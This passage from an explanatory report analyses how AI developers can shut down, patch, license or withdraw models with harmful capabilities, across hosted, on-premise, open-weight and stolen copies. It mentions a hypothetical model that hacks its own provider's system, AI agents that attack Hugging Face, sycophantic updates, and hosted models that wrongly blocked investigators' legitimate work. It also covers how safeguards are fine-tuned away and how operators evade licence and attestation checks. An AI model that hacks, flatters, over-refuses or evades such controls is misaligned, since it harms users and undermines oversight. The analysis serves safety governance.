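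The contract should also allow the provider to restrict the model in an emergency. In many service contracts, providers promise to keep a system available for a minimum share of the time. Without an exception for dangerous capabilities, such a promise could lead them to restore a model too early. O'Brien and colleagues also recommend settling refunds or service credits in advance, so that the people deciding on a shutdown know roughly what it will cost. AI companies could share large losses through a mutual insurance club, as shipowners do.

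Staff also need to practise. In one of O'Brien and colleagues' hypothetical cases, a model starts giving strange answers between 1 and 2am, and an automatic limit cuts off everyone except essential users. By 5am, the security team works out that someone or something has hacked the system. The chief executive and the head of security are asleep, but the company's written procedure allows the team's leader to order a full shutdown without waking them. The team later discovers that the model itself was responsible.

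O'Brien and colleagues also describe giving this authority to more employees. Any worker on Toyota's production line could pull a cord to stop it, and Amazon lets customer service staff withdraw a defective product from sale. If an AI company gave many employees this power, a dangerous model would be less likely to keep running while managers argued. The company would also have more unnecessary shutdowns, and after several of them, customers might move to a provider that was slower to stop its models.

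## Deployed copies that the vendor can still update

When a bank or an army runs a model on its own machines under contract with the vendor, the vendor can't block access at a gateway, but it may still be able to update the copy or disable it. How long a harmful capability remains in such copies depends on how the vendor can reach them and whether the operator (the organisation running the copy) can refuse.

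### Leading models on customers' machines

In 2025, Google's Gemini was about to become the first proprietary frontier model that customers could run on their own premises, according to TechTarget's *Google Gemini 2.5 Pro extends on-prem GenAI support*. Anthropic and OpenAI didn't offer this for their latest models. By May 2026, Musk's AI company was also bringing Grok to customers' Dell servers, while OpenAI connected its coding agent, Codex, to data stored on those servers, according to Techzine's *Dell announces AI Factory expansions at Dell Technologies World*.

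NVIDIA cites a Dell survey in which 67% of AI workloads ran outside the cloud. Dell sells servers for such workloads, and its figure counts everything from phones to rented space in data centres, so it gives little idea of how many frontier models run outside the cloud.

Google sells Gemini for use on customers' premises through Google Distributed Cloud. One version stays connected to Google, and the other is air-gapped, with no connection to outside networks. According to Google Cloud's *Overview of Gemini on GDC connected API*, Google supplies, deploys and manages the connected version's software, while the customer buys and maintains the hardware. SiliconANGLE (2025) reports that the platform has "zero-touch updates", which the customer's staff don't have to install.

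Updating an air-gapped copy takes more effort. In April 2026, the cloud company Cirrascale began offering Gemini on a single server with eight NVIDIA chips, which customers can keep in their own buildings. VentureBeat's *Google’s Gemini can now run on a single air-gapped server* (2026) reports that the server has to connect to Google briefly, over a private line, to load a new version. If the customer can never allow a connection, Cirrascale replaces the whole server. In Fierce Network's *Air-gapped clouds fill a weird niche*, a Google executive describes another method, in which customers fetch updates from a secure repository and install them without going online. All three methods require the customer's cooperation.

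Dell's *A Partnership Made for Data Control* advertises Gemini with one licence per server, "without limits, tracking or surprise costs". Customers with confidential data will like the lack of tracking, but it also prevents the vendor from noticing misuse. The vendor has to learn about a harmful capability from the operator or from other customers.

### How fast willing operators patch

Data on ordinary software show how long it takes to fix deployed copies. In one well-documented software case, attackers hit customers' own servers but not the hosted service.

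SharePoint is Microsoft's software for sharing documents within an organisation. Customers can run it on their own servers or use the hosted version, SharePoint Online. On July 19, 2025, Microsoft warned that attackers were exploiting a flaw in customers' servers. Its regular July update had only partly fixed the flaw, and GCVE's *Microsoft Sharepoint* (2025), a copy of an early version of the warning, says that no patch was available yet. Microsoft released patches over the next two days, finishing with the 2016 version.

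In *Customer guidance for SharePoint vulnerability CVE-2025-53770* (2025), Microsoft told customers that it was critical to replace their servers' cryptographic keys and restart the web service, as well as install the patch. An attacker who had copied the old keys could otherwise keep using them, even on a patched server. Microsoft advised customers who couldn't turn on a recommended scanning feature to consider taking the server off the internet until they had patched it.

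SharePoint Online was unaffected because the flaw existed only in the software for customers' own servers. Southern Methodist University, which uses SharePoint Online, credited Microsoft's "always-updated cloud" in *Microsoft SharePoint vulnerability 2025* (2025), but Microsoft didn't have to patch the hosted service. The case is therefore poor evidence that central patching is faster. It is better evidence of how much work a flaw creates for the operators of copies, each of whom had to carry out several steps during an attack.

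Many operators take weeks to fix known flaws. For the 2026 edition of its yearly data breach study, the American telecommunications company Verizon examined how more than 13,000 organisations dealt with flaws that attackers had already exploited, using a catalogue kept by the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency. CyberScoop reports that the organisations fully fixed only 26% of these flaws in 2025, down from 38% the year before, and that the median time to a full fix rose from 32 days to 43. According to Blizine (2026), they partially fixed another 58% and did nothing about the remaining 16%.

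These organisations had good reason to hurry. Verizon's *Vulnerability exploitation top breach entry point, 2026 industry-wide DBIR finds* (2026) reports that 31% of the breaches in the study began with attackers exploiting a flaw, making this the most common way in for the first time in the study's 19 years. Verizon's researchers blame the workload, as the number of catalogued flaws that a typical organisation had to patch rose by about half in a year.

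In the earlier worked example, where a fix is ready on day 13, invented patching rates gave 50.6 days of full use out of 90. If 16% of copies never get the patch and half of the others have it after 43 days, the same formula gives about 62 days. That figure may be too high for AI models, since a company with a single AI server has less to patch than one with a flaw on thousands of laptops. It may also be too low, because the calculation treats the partially fixed flaws as completely fixed.

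Vendors can update deployed copies faster than this. Web browsers such as Chrome download updates in the background and install them when the user restarts the program, so a fix can reach a large share of users within days. Many phones install updates overnight. The vendor keeps a channel to every copy, and updates install unless the user takes steps to avoid them, whereas SharePoint customers had to act to get a fix. Vendors can use the same channels to update the small models that now run on phones and laptops, such as Google's Gemini Nano. If 95% of copies update themselves in three days on average and the rest never do, exposure in the worked example falls to 19.7 days, not far above the hosted model's 13.9.

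### Operators who want to keep the capability

A company with a flaw in its SharePoint server wants the patch, even if it takes six weeks to install, because the company is the likely victim of an attack. A criminal group that uses a model to write exploits will refuse any patch that removes this capability, because the group benefits from it and the victims are other people. If every operator refuses, exposure in the worked example lasts all 90 days, however quickly the vendor detects the problem and builds a fix.

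Most operators aren't criminals, and whether they want a patch depends on what it fixes. The table gives four invented cases.

| Operator and problem | Who suffers the harm | Likely response to a patch |
|---|---|---|
| A bank's model sends confidential files to outsiders when an email contains hidden instructions | The bank and its customers | Wants it, but may be slow |
| A law firm's model can give detailed help with biological weapons | The public | Has no use for the capability, but little reason to hurry |
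| A security firm's model can write exploits | The public, if someone misuses it | Wants to keep the capability for legitimate tests |
| A criminal group's model can write exploits | The group's victims | Refuses |

The bank's model has a fault, and Verizon's figures are a reasonable guide to how fast the bank will fix it. The other three models have a harmful capability. The law firm might install the patch with its next routine update. The security firm means no harm, but the patch would take away something it paid for. It might accept a narrower restriction, such as one that lets approved staff keep the capability.

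The person misusing the model is also not always its operator. If an employee of the bank asks its private model for exploits, the bank will probably want to stop them. Cirrascale's management software lets administrators rank users and limit how much each role can use the model. A customer with such tools has its own small gateway and can restrict all its employees at once. A private copy at an ordinary company may therefore be about as easy to correct as a hosted one, if the company looks for misuse.

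A lawful operator can also reject the vendor's control on principle. Defense One (2026) reported that in February 2026 Claude was the only frontier model on the US military's classified networks. The Pentagon objected to Anthropic's usage policies, which ruled out autonomous weapons and mass surveillance. It then designated Anthropic a supply chain risk, and the dispute went to court. AI News' *Anthropic denies it could sabotage AI tools during war* (2026) describes the government's argument that Anthropic could disrupt military operations by turning Claude off or pushing harmful updates.

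Ramasamy, in a statement for Anthropic, replied that the company "does not maintain any back door or remote 'kill switch'". He wrote that its staff couldn't log into a military system to change or disable the models, and that it could supply updates only with the government's approval. Axios' *Anthropic* (2026) reports that the company told a federal appeals court in April that it had no visibility into its models and no technical ability to control them once the Pentagon had deployed them.

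Anthropic had a legal interest in saying this, since its defence was that it couldn't interfere. Still, the claim is plausible for software on a classified network. If it is true, Anthropic could not have removed a harmful capability from these copies without the Pentagon's consent. In June, by contrast, the company withdrew Fable 5 from the public within hours.

The Pentagon also set the deadline for removing Claude from its networks. It allowed six months, although Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?* reports that swapping models on a classified network takes minutes. Retraining the people who relied on Claude takes much longer, and the military had to check that replacements worked as expected. Anthropic had promised to keep its models available for as long as required. These terms were reasonable for an orderly change of supplier, but six months would be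 far too long for removing a dangerous capability.

### Encrypted weights in protected hardware

A vendor that doesn't trust the operator can try to build its control into the machine. The main method is confidential computing, in which processors keep a program and its data in a protected part of memory that the machine's own administrators can't read. NVIDIA's *Attestation and Key-Release Flow* sets out twelve steps, which come down to five:

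1. The vendor encrypts the weights, signs the software that will run them, and sets the conditions for releasing the key.
2. The operator's machine starts this software inside a confidential virtual machine, which is a simulated computer in protected memory.
3. The machine produces evidence of which chips, firmware and software it is running, a process that engineers call attestation. The evidence incorporates a new random number from the verifier, so an operator can't reuse an old answer.
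4. A key-release service compares the evidence with the vendor's conditions. It refuses the key if, for example, the firmware is unexpected or someone has disabled a security feature.
5. If everything matches, the service sends the key into protected memory, where the software decrypts the weights and starts answering requests.

The operator can then use the model but can't read its weights, so it can't copy them or fine-tune the safeguards away. If the approved software includes a classifier, the operator can't remove that either. The vendor could also force an update by withdrawing approval from the old version of the software. Machines that still had that version would fail the check the next time they requested the key.

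Under this plan, the machine needs the key only when it starts. A copy that is already running has its decrypted weights in memory, so an operator can keep a capability by not restarting the machine. The plan also fails if the operator runs the key-release service or can corrupt the people who do.

NVIDIA's *Trust & Threat Model* lists other threats that the company's design doesn't protect against. They include physical attacks, flaws in the software that runs the model, and side channels, which reveal secrets indirectly, for example through the time a calculation takes. Physical attacks are a bigger concern here than in the vendor's own data centre, because the operator has the machine and can work on it undisturbed.

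Cirrascale's chief executive, Dave Driggers, told VentureBeat that the company's server also keeps Gemini only in memory that loses its contents when the power goes off. If someone violates the protected mode, the machine shuts down and records the violation, and the customer has to send it back. These measures make the weights hard to steal, but they don't let Google stop a customer who asks Gemini for exploits without tampering with the machine.

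Protected hardware also doesn't help the vendor find out about such requests. NVIDIA's design prevents the vendor from accessing the operator's stored data and logs, because customers buy private copies for privacy. The vendor regains some of the power to withdraw a model that a gateway would give it, but lacks the records it would need to decide when to do so.

The technology is already on the market. NVIDIA's *Release Notes* describe the first general release of one of its designs, which supports its H100 and H200 chips. NVIDIA claims in *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won’t Slow You Down* that protected systems keep 98% of their normal performance. If that is right, lost speed is no longer a serious objection to using the technology.

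It is harder to tell how well the protection would withstand an operator determined to break it. NVIDIA hasn't published full specifications, so outsiders have trouble checking the design for flaws. *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified* (2025), an independent study, had to piece together how the system works from scattered sources.

### Licences that expire unless renewed

A vendor can keep the ability to disable a deployed copy by giving it a temporary licence. The copy has to renew the licence at regular intervals, and stops working if it can't. To withdraw the model, the vendor refuses the next renewal, which it can do without the operator's consent and without sending anything to the machine.

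If ordinary software checks whether a licence has expired, the operator can defeat the check by editing the program to skip it or by setting the computer's clock back. Protected hardware makes both harder, since an edited program fails attestation and never gets the key. The security of an expiring licence therefore depends largely on the security of the hardware that enforces it.

Google's connected version of Gemini already works roughly like this. Google Cloud's *How it works* explains that the customer's server maintains a "heartbeat", a continuing exchange with Google that verifies the protected software. If the heartbeat stops for more than 30 minutes, the virtual machines running the model shut down until it resumes. Google presents this as a security measure, but it could presumably also withdraw a model by refusing to verify the software.

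The product is still fairly limited. It entered public preview on September 3, 2025, according to Google Cloud's *Gemini on Google Distributed Cloud connected API release notes* (2025). Google's documentation lists one supported model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, and one approved hardware configuration. Gemini 3.0 was in preview on Dell servers by May 2026.

How fast a licence works depends on how long it lasts. Suppose each licence lasts *L* days, the renewal dates of different copies are evenly spaced, and the vendor stops renewing on day *D*. The average copy then runs for another *L*/2 days, so the exposure is

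$$E = D + \frac{L}{2}$$

as long as every licence runs out before the count ends. With *D* = 13, monthly licences give 28 days of full use. With annual licences, only about a fifth of copies would have stopped by day 90, and the exposure would be about 82 days. The table compares these results with the ways of patching described above.

| How the vendor reaches the copies | Days of full use, out of 90 |
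|---|---|
| Heartbeat with a 30-minute limit | 13.0 |
| Automatic updates for 95% of copies, in three days on average | 19.7 |
| Monthly licence | 28 |
| Patches at about the pace in Verizon's study | 62 |
| Annual licence | 82 |
| No copy gets the patch | 90 |

The heartbeat does slightly better than the hosted model's 13.9 days because it stops the whole model, while the hosted provider's block lets 1% of use through. The figures for patches and automatic updates assume that most operators cooperate. Those for licences and the heartbeat also apply to operators who refuse, unless they can break the hardware. All the figures assume that the vendor is ready to act on day 13, which may be optimistic if it can't see how customers use the model.

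Short licences make the model less dependable. With Google's limit, a hospital whose internet connection fails for 31 minutes also loses the model. A fault in the vendor's licensing system could shut down all its customers' copies at once. A vendor can reduce these risks by allowing a few days between renewals, but a harmful capability could then stay available for a few more days.

A machine that is never online can't use a heartbeat. HPE's *Locked down by design* (2025) advertises a private cloud that can run indefinitely without an internet connection, and presents this as an advantage over services that need periodic access. For such customers, a vendor could write a fixed expiry date into the licence and deliver renewals by hand. The protected hardware would then need a clock that the operator can't reset. Cirrascale's replacement servers could serve a similar purpose if the contract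 required customers to return each server by a certain date, though an operator who wanted to keep the model could refuse to return the server.

The customers who most need disconnected copies may also be the least willing to accept an expiry date. An army can't risk losing a model during an operation because a renewal didn't arrive. The government's lawyers made a similar objection in court when they argued that Anthropic might turn Claude off during a war.

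## Open, leaked and stolen weights

Anthropic may have been unable to switch off Claude on the Pentagon's networks, but it had a contract and knew who held the copies. The developer of an open-weight model usually has no such contract and may never learn who has the weights, because anyone can download them, change them and pass them on. A leak or theft can put the developer of a hosted model in much the same position.

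### What the developer loses

OpenAI was able to roll back the sycophantic GPT-4o update for everyone who used ChatGPT. Casper and colleagues contrast GPT-4o with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model from OpenAI. If gpt-oss-120b had the same fault, OpenAI could publish a better version and ask people to switch, but it couldn't force them to.

| Power | GPT-4o on OpenAI's servers | A downloaded copy of gpt-oss-120b |
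|---|---|---|
| Monitoring | OpenAI can search its logs for misuse | Only the holder can see the prompts |
| Bans | OpenAI can close an account | There is no account to close |
| Filters around the model | Every request passes through them | The holder can leave them out |
| Updates | They reach all users at once | They reach holders who install them |
| Rollback | OpenAI sends all requests to an older version | The holder chooses the version |

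Developers must monitor how their models are used to know which users to ban. In 2026, Anthropic revealed that people had used Claude in ways that could support the development of biological weapons. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* reports that the company banned and reported the accounts, and used its findings to strengthen its safeguards. If these people had used a downloaded model instead, its developer couldn't have found them by monitoring.

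A developer can publish a filter along with the weights, but nobody has to run it. The UK AI Security Institute's *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems* still describes such filters as useful against accidents and unskilled misuse, and for companies that want to build safeguards into their products.

Refusals that the developer trained into the model are part of the weights, so the holder can't simply leave them out, but can train the model further until it stops refusing. Casper and colleagues report that people have fine-tuned thousands of open-weight text models for this purpose. The security company ThreatDown counted 75 new models without safeguards on Hugging Face in July 2025 and 822 in April 2026, the highest monthly figure. These figures count uploads, not users, so they are weak evidence of how much misuse occurs, but they suggest that such models are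 easy to find.

Holders of a model's weights can also weaken its safeguards by accident. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) cites a study in which small, well-meant changes during fine-tuning damaged a model's safety training. Standard tests often miss such damage, so a company might not know that its adapted copy is less safe than the original.

A licence can forbid harmful uses, but the developer can act only on violations it finds. Özcan and colleagues cite Meta's open-weight models, which were allegedly used for Chinese military purposes although the licence explicitly prohibited this. Even a court order against one holder would leave everyone else's copies working.

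### Leaks and thefts

The best-known leak is that of Meta's language model LLaMA. In February 2023, Meta offered the weights to researchers who applied for them, a kind of allowlist. About a week later, someone posted them on the internet forum 4chan as a torrent, which lets users download pieces of a file from one another. Meta could ask websites to remove copies, but there was no central server to shut down. The provider of a hosted model can remove a dishonest member from its allowlist, but an allowlist for weights may fail completely the first time a member shares them.

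More recent incidents at AI companies exposed things other than model weights. In March 2026, Anthropic accidentally published 500,000 lines of source code for Claude Code, according to an AI-generated summary on the OECD's *Anthropic Faces AI Model Theft by Chinese Firms* (2026). The code is for the software around the model. People who copied it might build a similar product, but they would still have to send requests to Anthropic to get answers from Claude.

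In April, a small group gained unauthorised use of Claude Mythos. AllSides' *A group of users leaked Anthropic's AI model Mythos* (2026), summarising Bloomberg, says that one member worked for Anthropic as an outside contractor. The group used this access, and information that hackers had taken from a training company called Mercor, to guess where the model was. Although the headline says the model was leaked, the summary describes people using it and doesn't mention anyone copying its weights. If they only sent it requests, Anthropic could end their access by closing the route they used, once it had found that route. The group reportedly still had access when Bloomberg published its story.

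The OECD summary also covers Anthropic's accusation that Chinese firms used large networks of accounts to extract Claude's capabilities. A company can do this by collecting a model's answers and training its own model to imitate them. The resulting model may be weaker than the original, but the original's provider has no control over it. The provider can ban the accounts to stop further collection, but it can't remove what that model has already learned.

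Stealing the weights would give an attacker the full model. ProtoThema's *No one is safe* (2026), relaying the Financial Times, reports that security assessments rated OpenAI and Anthropic at or slightly below level three on a five-level scale from the research organisation RAND. Companies at this level can withstand conventional attacks but remain vulnerable to states with advanced espionage capabilities. The ratings come from two unnamed people, and the article doesn't claim that anyone has stolen a model. Anthropic said protection against state-backed attackers needs more investment, while OpenAI said it used several layers of protection. Tighter security would slow the companies' research, because fewer employees could work freely with the models.

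Whether all use of a model passes through the gateway depends on who hosts the model and how well the provider secures the weights. A thief could run a stolen copy outside the gateway without the provider noticing, and would have good reason to hide it. By contrast, the release of an open-weight model is public, so researchers can test the model and likely victims can prepare.

A theft would probably give fewer people access to the model than a public release, especially if a government kept it for its own use. The largest models also need a lot of specialised hardware to run. But a foreign intelligence service could do far more damage with a powerful hacking model than most people who download one. Shutting down central access would not disable the stolen copy, and it could make matters worse, because honest customers would lose a tool they might need for defence while the thief kept it.

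### Removing a model from repositories

A developer or repository can still stop new downloads. The UK AI Security Institute says this can slow a model's spread.

Removing a model from download helps more the sooner somebody notices the danger. Casper and colleagues give a figure of 3 million downloads a month for gpt-oss-120b, or about 100,000 a day. At that rate, a model removed on day 13 would already have been downloaded about 1.3 million times, and one removed on day 63 about 6.3 million times. Fewer people than that would have a copy, since automated systems often download the same file repeatedly, but a single holder can upload the model again.

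In August 2024, the company Runway deleted the Hugging Face page where it had published Stable Diffusion 1.5, an image generator from 2022. Software that fetched the model from that page stopped working until developers changed the address. But other people had kept the weights, and a copy soon appeared elsewhere on the site. Casper and colleagues list the Stable Diffusion 1.x family among the models that research from 2025 identified as common tools for making deepfakes. Runway's withdrawal probably inconvenienced honest developers more than people who wanted to misuse the model.

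Hosting sites can act quickly when they recognise a problem. In spring 2026, somebody uploaded to Hugging Face an imitation of OpenAI's Privacy Filter, an open-weight model that removes personal information from text. The imitation installed software that stole data from users' computers. The Hacker News' *Fake OpenAI Privacy Filter Repo Hits #1 on Hugging Face* (2026) reports that the imitation reached about 244,000 downloads within 18 hours before Hugging Face disabled it, though the attackers may have inflated the count. Investigators found six more repositories with similar malicious code. Even a fast removal may therefore come after many people have a copy, and the same material may be on other pages.

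A model with a harmful capability is much harder to recognise than the malicious script in the Privacy Filter case, which could be read without testing the model. A capability is encoded in billions of numbers, and someone has to run the model to find it. Casper and colleagues say that platforms such as Hugging Face struggle to find models that violate their rules. Testing every upload would be expensive, particularly if the tests included retraining each model to see what it might do afterwards.

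A repository that has decided to remove one model only needs to find that model's descendants. Researchers can test whether two models were trained independently by comparing their weights. Casper and colleagues estimate that mapping all family relationships on a site like Hugging Face would take millions of comparisons, but a search for one model's descendants needs only one comparison per upload. These methods have trouble with models that combine several parents, and someone may be able to disguise a model's origin. Developers can also put a watermark, a hidden identifying pattern, into the weights, but fine-tuning and other common changes can make it undetectable.

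### Hosts as partial gateways

Many people use open-weight models through a company that hosts them on its own servers, because they don't have suitable chips or find it more convenient. The host has the same powers as any other provider, including the power to stop serving a model. Unless the developer is also the host or has a contract with it, the developer can only ask the host to stop.

It's hard to know how much use of open-weight models goes through hosts. Casper and colleagues note that researchers have trouble tracking the models' spread and use. Download counts don't help much, because a host might download a model once and serve it to a million people, while a single developer's automated tests might download it every night.

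The worked example shows how much the share matters. Suppose a fraction *h* of all use goes through hosts, and they all block the harmful capability on day *D*. If everyone else keeps using it until day *H*, the exposure is

$$E = D + (1-h)(H-D)$$

With *D* = 13 and *H* = 90, hosts that serve 60% of use would reduce the exposure from 90 days of full use to 43.8. Hosts that serve 90% would reduce it to 20.7, fairly close to the 13.9 days for a model with a single gateway.

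These results assume that blocked users give up. If hosts serve 60% of use and a quarter of the users they block switch to their own copies, exposure rises from 43.8 to 55.4 days. Some would also switch to a host that hasn't blocked anything. People who want exploits for a real attack have more reason to switch than people who never cared about the capability, so blocking would probably reduce casual misuse far more than determined misuse.

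### Warnings and safer successors

When a fault in a downloaded model harms the user, a warning may be enough to get the user to fix it. A bank, for example, will want to know if its model leaks confidential files. The developer can announce the fault on the model's page and publish a repaired version, but may not know the bank has a copy, so the bank has to watch for announcements.

The developer can also try to make the old model obsolete by releasing a safer replacement, as the UK AI Security Institute suggests. Most people will switch if the new model is better at their work. This could gradually reduce the number of hosts and applications that use the old model, but people who want the harmful capability will keep using it unless the new model has that capability too.

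If the developer can't take the capability away from attackers, it can warn their likely targets, such as the makers of programs that the model can exploit. The *Singapore Consensus* (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026), a set of research priorities from more than 100 contributors, argues that society can't rely on prevention alone once weights are public. It recommends measures such as faster repair of software flaws and screening of orders for synthetic DNA. These measures also protect against stolen and hosted models, but they take much longer to put in place than a change at a gateway.

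### Testing for the worst case before release

Corrections made after release reach few of the people who intend harm, so a developer has to do most of its safety work beforehand. Özcan and colleagues report that the European Union's voluntary code of practice acknowledges the difficulty of monitoring open-weight models after release, and encourages developers to concentrate on earlier safeguards, documentation and warnings to people who will build on the model.

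An ordinary safety test examines the model as the developer plans to publish it. This isn't enough for open weights, because a model that refuses dangerous requests during the test may comply after someone retrains it. The UK AI Security Institute therefore recommends audits in which testers have full access to the model and fine-tune it to be harmful. Its researchers consider these audits and the filtering of training data two of the most important techniques for open-weight models.

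OpenAI ran a test of this kind before it released gpt-oss in August 2025. It trained versions of the model to be as capable as possible in biology and in hacking. According to OpenAI, these versions were less capable than its hosted model o3, which was below the company's "High" risk threshold in both fields. They were at most slightly better at biology than existing open-weight models.

This was a more demanding test than asking the published model dangerous questions, but it may still have underestimated the risk. Other people can apply new training methods and tools to the same weights for years, and OpenAI can't withdraw the model if someone gets better results than its own team did. The comparison with o3 also describes the situation in 2025.

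Few other developers seem to run such tests. Casper and colleagues read the technical reports for the ten most popular open-weight language models of 2025, each from a different organisation. Only gpt-oss came with published results on harmful fine-tuning. Six reports mentioned filtering or otherwise selecting training data for safety, some in only a sentence or two. None mentioned a staged release or training the model to resist tampering. The survey covers only what developers reported, and some may have taken precautions they did not mention.

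### Keeping dangerous knowledge out of the weights

Bengio and Kankanhalli's *Singapore Consensus* calls careful selection of training data the safeguard that is currently hardest to remove after release. Disabling a model's refusals can't recover knowledge the model never learned, so anyone who wants that knowledge in the model has to teach it.

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested how well knowledge related to biological threats can be kept out of a model. They used WMDP-Bio, a public multiple-choice test that covers this knowledge but is meant to be harmless itself, and did not train models on actual instructions for weapons.

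Their filter has two stages. The first searched the training data for key terms, which a language model had compiled from about 24,000 documents on the subject. This search took little computing power because it only matched words. Nearly 92% of the documents in the main training set passed without further checks. Documents with at least two listed terms could go to the second stage, where a small classifier judged whether the text contained the unwanted knowledge or was, for example, an ordinary biology article. Filtering took less than 1% of the computing power needed to train the model.

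The researchers tried a strict filter that skipped the classifier and removed every document the word list flagged, which was 8.4% of the documents in the main training stage and 9.4% in the final one. A milder version used the classifier in the final stage and removed only 5.0% there, so the classifier cleared almost half of the flagged documents. A word list alone evidently discards a lot of harmless text, though the researchers found no loss of unrelated abilities in the models they trained.

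The researchers then trained several models from scratch, with and without filtering, each with 6.9 billion weights and on 550 billion tokens of text. To simulate an attacker, they fine-tuned the models on text about biological threats. The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps of this training on 300 million tokens, more than ten times as much as models with safeguards added after the main training.

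This is a large improvement over earlier methods, but 300 million tokens is only about 0.05% of the models' original training text. Casper and colleagues note that an attack with thousands of steps may still take only minutes and cost tens of dollars. Attackers may find it harder to get suitable training text, but researchers don't yet know how much this would slow them down.

Filtering also failed when the researchers supplied the missing information with the question. A model trained without information about a dangerous pathogen can still answer questions about it when given a scientific paper on the subject. This matters more now that many models can search the web. A company hosting the model could remove the search tool, but someone with the weights can connect the model to any tool.

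The researchers found that filtering worked better when combined with "circuit breaking", which trains a model to disrupt its own internal processing of harmful material. The combination helped against supplied documents, which filtering alone couldn't handle. However, none of the defences they tested withstood fine-tuning combined with supplied documents.

How far the results apply to leading models is also uncertain. Even the unfiltered model was fairly weak. The researchers stopped training it when it answered about half the WMDP-Bio questions correctly, and guessing would get a quarter right. A much larger model might work out missing facts from harmless ones it had learned. Casper and colleagues report that one attempt to filter the training data of gpt-oss was ineffective, though they think the filter's details may explain this.

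Exploit writing is probably harder to filter out than biology. A developer can remove much of what a model learns about dangerous viruses and still sell a good programming assistant. The skills for hacking and defending software overlap much more, and Casper and colleagues list this overlap among the unsolved problems for filtering.

### Training models to resist tampering

Developers could also try to make later retraining fail. In one common approach, researchers simulate harmful fine-tuning during training and adjust the weights to make it as ineffective as possible. If this worked reliably, people couldn't remove the safeguards from a published or stolen model.

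So far, defences against harmful training don't work reliably. Papers that introduce these defences often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of harmful training examples. Casper and colleagues find that when other researchers attack the same defences, the best ones last for only several hundred training steps. Defences that last longer tend to make the model less knowledgeable and less fluent.

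These results probably differ because developers test against the attacks they had in mind. Casper and colleagues note that most methods train against a narrow range of tampering, while an attacker can vary the data, the settings and the type of change. They conclude that enough fine-tuning can undo any model's safeguards, so the realistic goal is to make doing so expensive. The *Singapore Consensus* still listed reliable removal of dangerous knowledge from open models as a research priority in July 2026.

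### Releasing a model in stages

A developer can put off publishing a model's weights, which is irreversible, by releasing the model in stages. It might first let a small group use the model through a gateway, then open the gateway to the public, then let customers fine-tune the model on its servers, and publish the weights only if nothing serious has gone wrong. Until it publishes them, it can still change or withdraw the model for everyone.

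The fine-tuning stage could be especially informative because it shows what people do when they can modify the model. Casper and colleagues note that a developer would typically not want to block harmful training data at this stage, since doing so would hide the kind of misuse that will be possible after release. The developer would therefore accept some temporary risk to learn about the larger, permanent risk of releasing the model.

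How long should the stages last? Suppose that outsiders find a particular danger after an average of *m* days and are equally likely to find it on each day. The probability that they find it within *s* days is

$$P = 1 - e^{-s/m}$$

If *m*, the average time before the danger is revealed, is 60 days, a one-month trial would reveal it 39% of the time, a three-month trial 78% and a six-month trial 95%. The 60-day average is an assumption, but a short trial with a few selected customers is unlikely to reveal much about rare or hidden misuse. Attackers may also wait for the weights so that nobody can watch them.

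Technical methods could add stages between a gateway and full release. In a split deployment, users run part of the model on their own machines and the developer keeps the rest. The developer can stop the model by switching off its part. But the two parts have to exchange data for every token, which slows the model down, and attackers may be able to reconstruct the developer's part if it is small. Another method, homomorphic encryption, lets a computer calculate with data that stays encrypted. Casper and colleagues say current systems are practical for models with tens of millions of weights, while gpt-oss-120b has more than a thousand times as many.

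### How open weights help safety

Open weights also make it easier for outsiders to find and repair flaws. The layer-by-layer study of unlearning described earlier needed access to numbers inside the model, which a typical API doesn't provide. Casper and colleagues credit the release of DeepSeek R1, a Chinese reasoning model, with enabling independent safety research on a model close to the frontier. *Deep Ignorance* released its models so that others could study how filtering changes them.

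Someone who finds a flaw in an open-weight model can publish a repaired version without waiting for the developer. When Barton-Cooper reported a universal jailbreak to xAI and received only an automated reply, he could not fix Grok himself. A repaired open model reaches only the people who install it, but hosts can install it for all their users.

Defenders may also need a model that nobody else can restrict. After OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, Hugging Face's investigators tried to analyze the attackers' code with hosted models, including Claude Opus and Fable. CBS News reports that the models' safeguards mistook this work for an attempt to write an exploit and blocked it, so the investigators used open-weight models. An allowlist might have solved the problem if Hugging Face had already been on it, but a company has little time to apply during an attack.

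Finally, people who hold the weights can keep a version they trust. GPT-4o's users received the sycophantic update whether they wanted it or not, and Fable 5's customers lost their model for 18 days in a dispute about a bypass that may have been harmless. A hospital that has spent months testing a downloaded model can keep using that version. But it has to watch for warnings and install fixes itself, because the developer can't do either.

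## Whether the capability remains available elsewhere

Shutting down a model within minutes prevents little harm if people can get the same help from another model the same day. The fifth premise of the claim is that people cannot get the same help elsewhere. Whether this is true depends on the capability and on when the shutdown happens, because other developers keep catching up.

### Marginal risk

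Marginal risk is the risk a model adds beyond what people could already do without it. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, apply the idea to open-weight models. They ask how far these models increase the risk of intentional misuse beyond closed models or older technologies, such as web search. Their assessment has six steps:

1. Identify the threat, including who would misuse the model, how, and with what resources.
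2. Establish how much of this risk exists without open models.
3. Establish how well society already defends against it.
4. Look for evidence that open models add to the risk, given the first three steps.
5. Consider how easily defenders could adapt to whatever is new.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions.

Kapoor and colleagues checked seven earlier studies of misuse against these steps and found six incomplete. They conclude that these six studies couldn't show by themselves that open models had made anyone less safe, not that the studies were wrong. For example, a language model can give accurate information about dangerous viruses, but much of that information is already on the internet.

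The same steps we use to assess how much risk a new model adds also work for assessing how much risk goes away when a provider withdraws an existing one, given everything that remains available.

Kapoor and colleagues judged in February 2024 that open models added little risk in automated vulnerability detection, because they knew of no evidence that attackers had successfully used open models for this purpose. They also assumed that defenders would keep having better access to the best tools. Both points look weaker after 2026.

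### One capability at two dates

Suppose Anthropic had withdrawn Claude Mythos Preview, announced in April 2026, because it could write exploits. According to the Anthropic publication *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026), Mythos Preview was the first model that could build sophisticated exploits from start to finish on its own. Anthropic had given it only to selected defenders, so suppose also that a criminal group with some money but no expert exploit writers had got into a defender's account.

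Without AI, the group could use fuzzing tools, which feed a program unusual inputs until it breaks, or Metasploit, a free toolkit for testing defences. Attackers used both long before language models. But these tools don't replace an expert, and a group that could easily hire one would have had less need for Mythos Preview.

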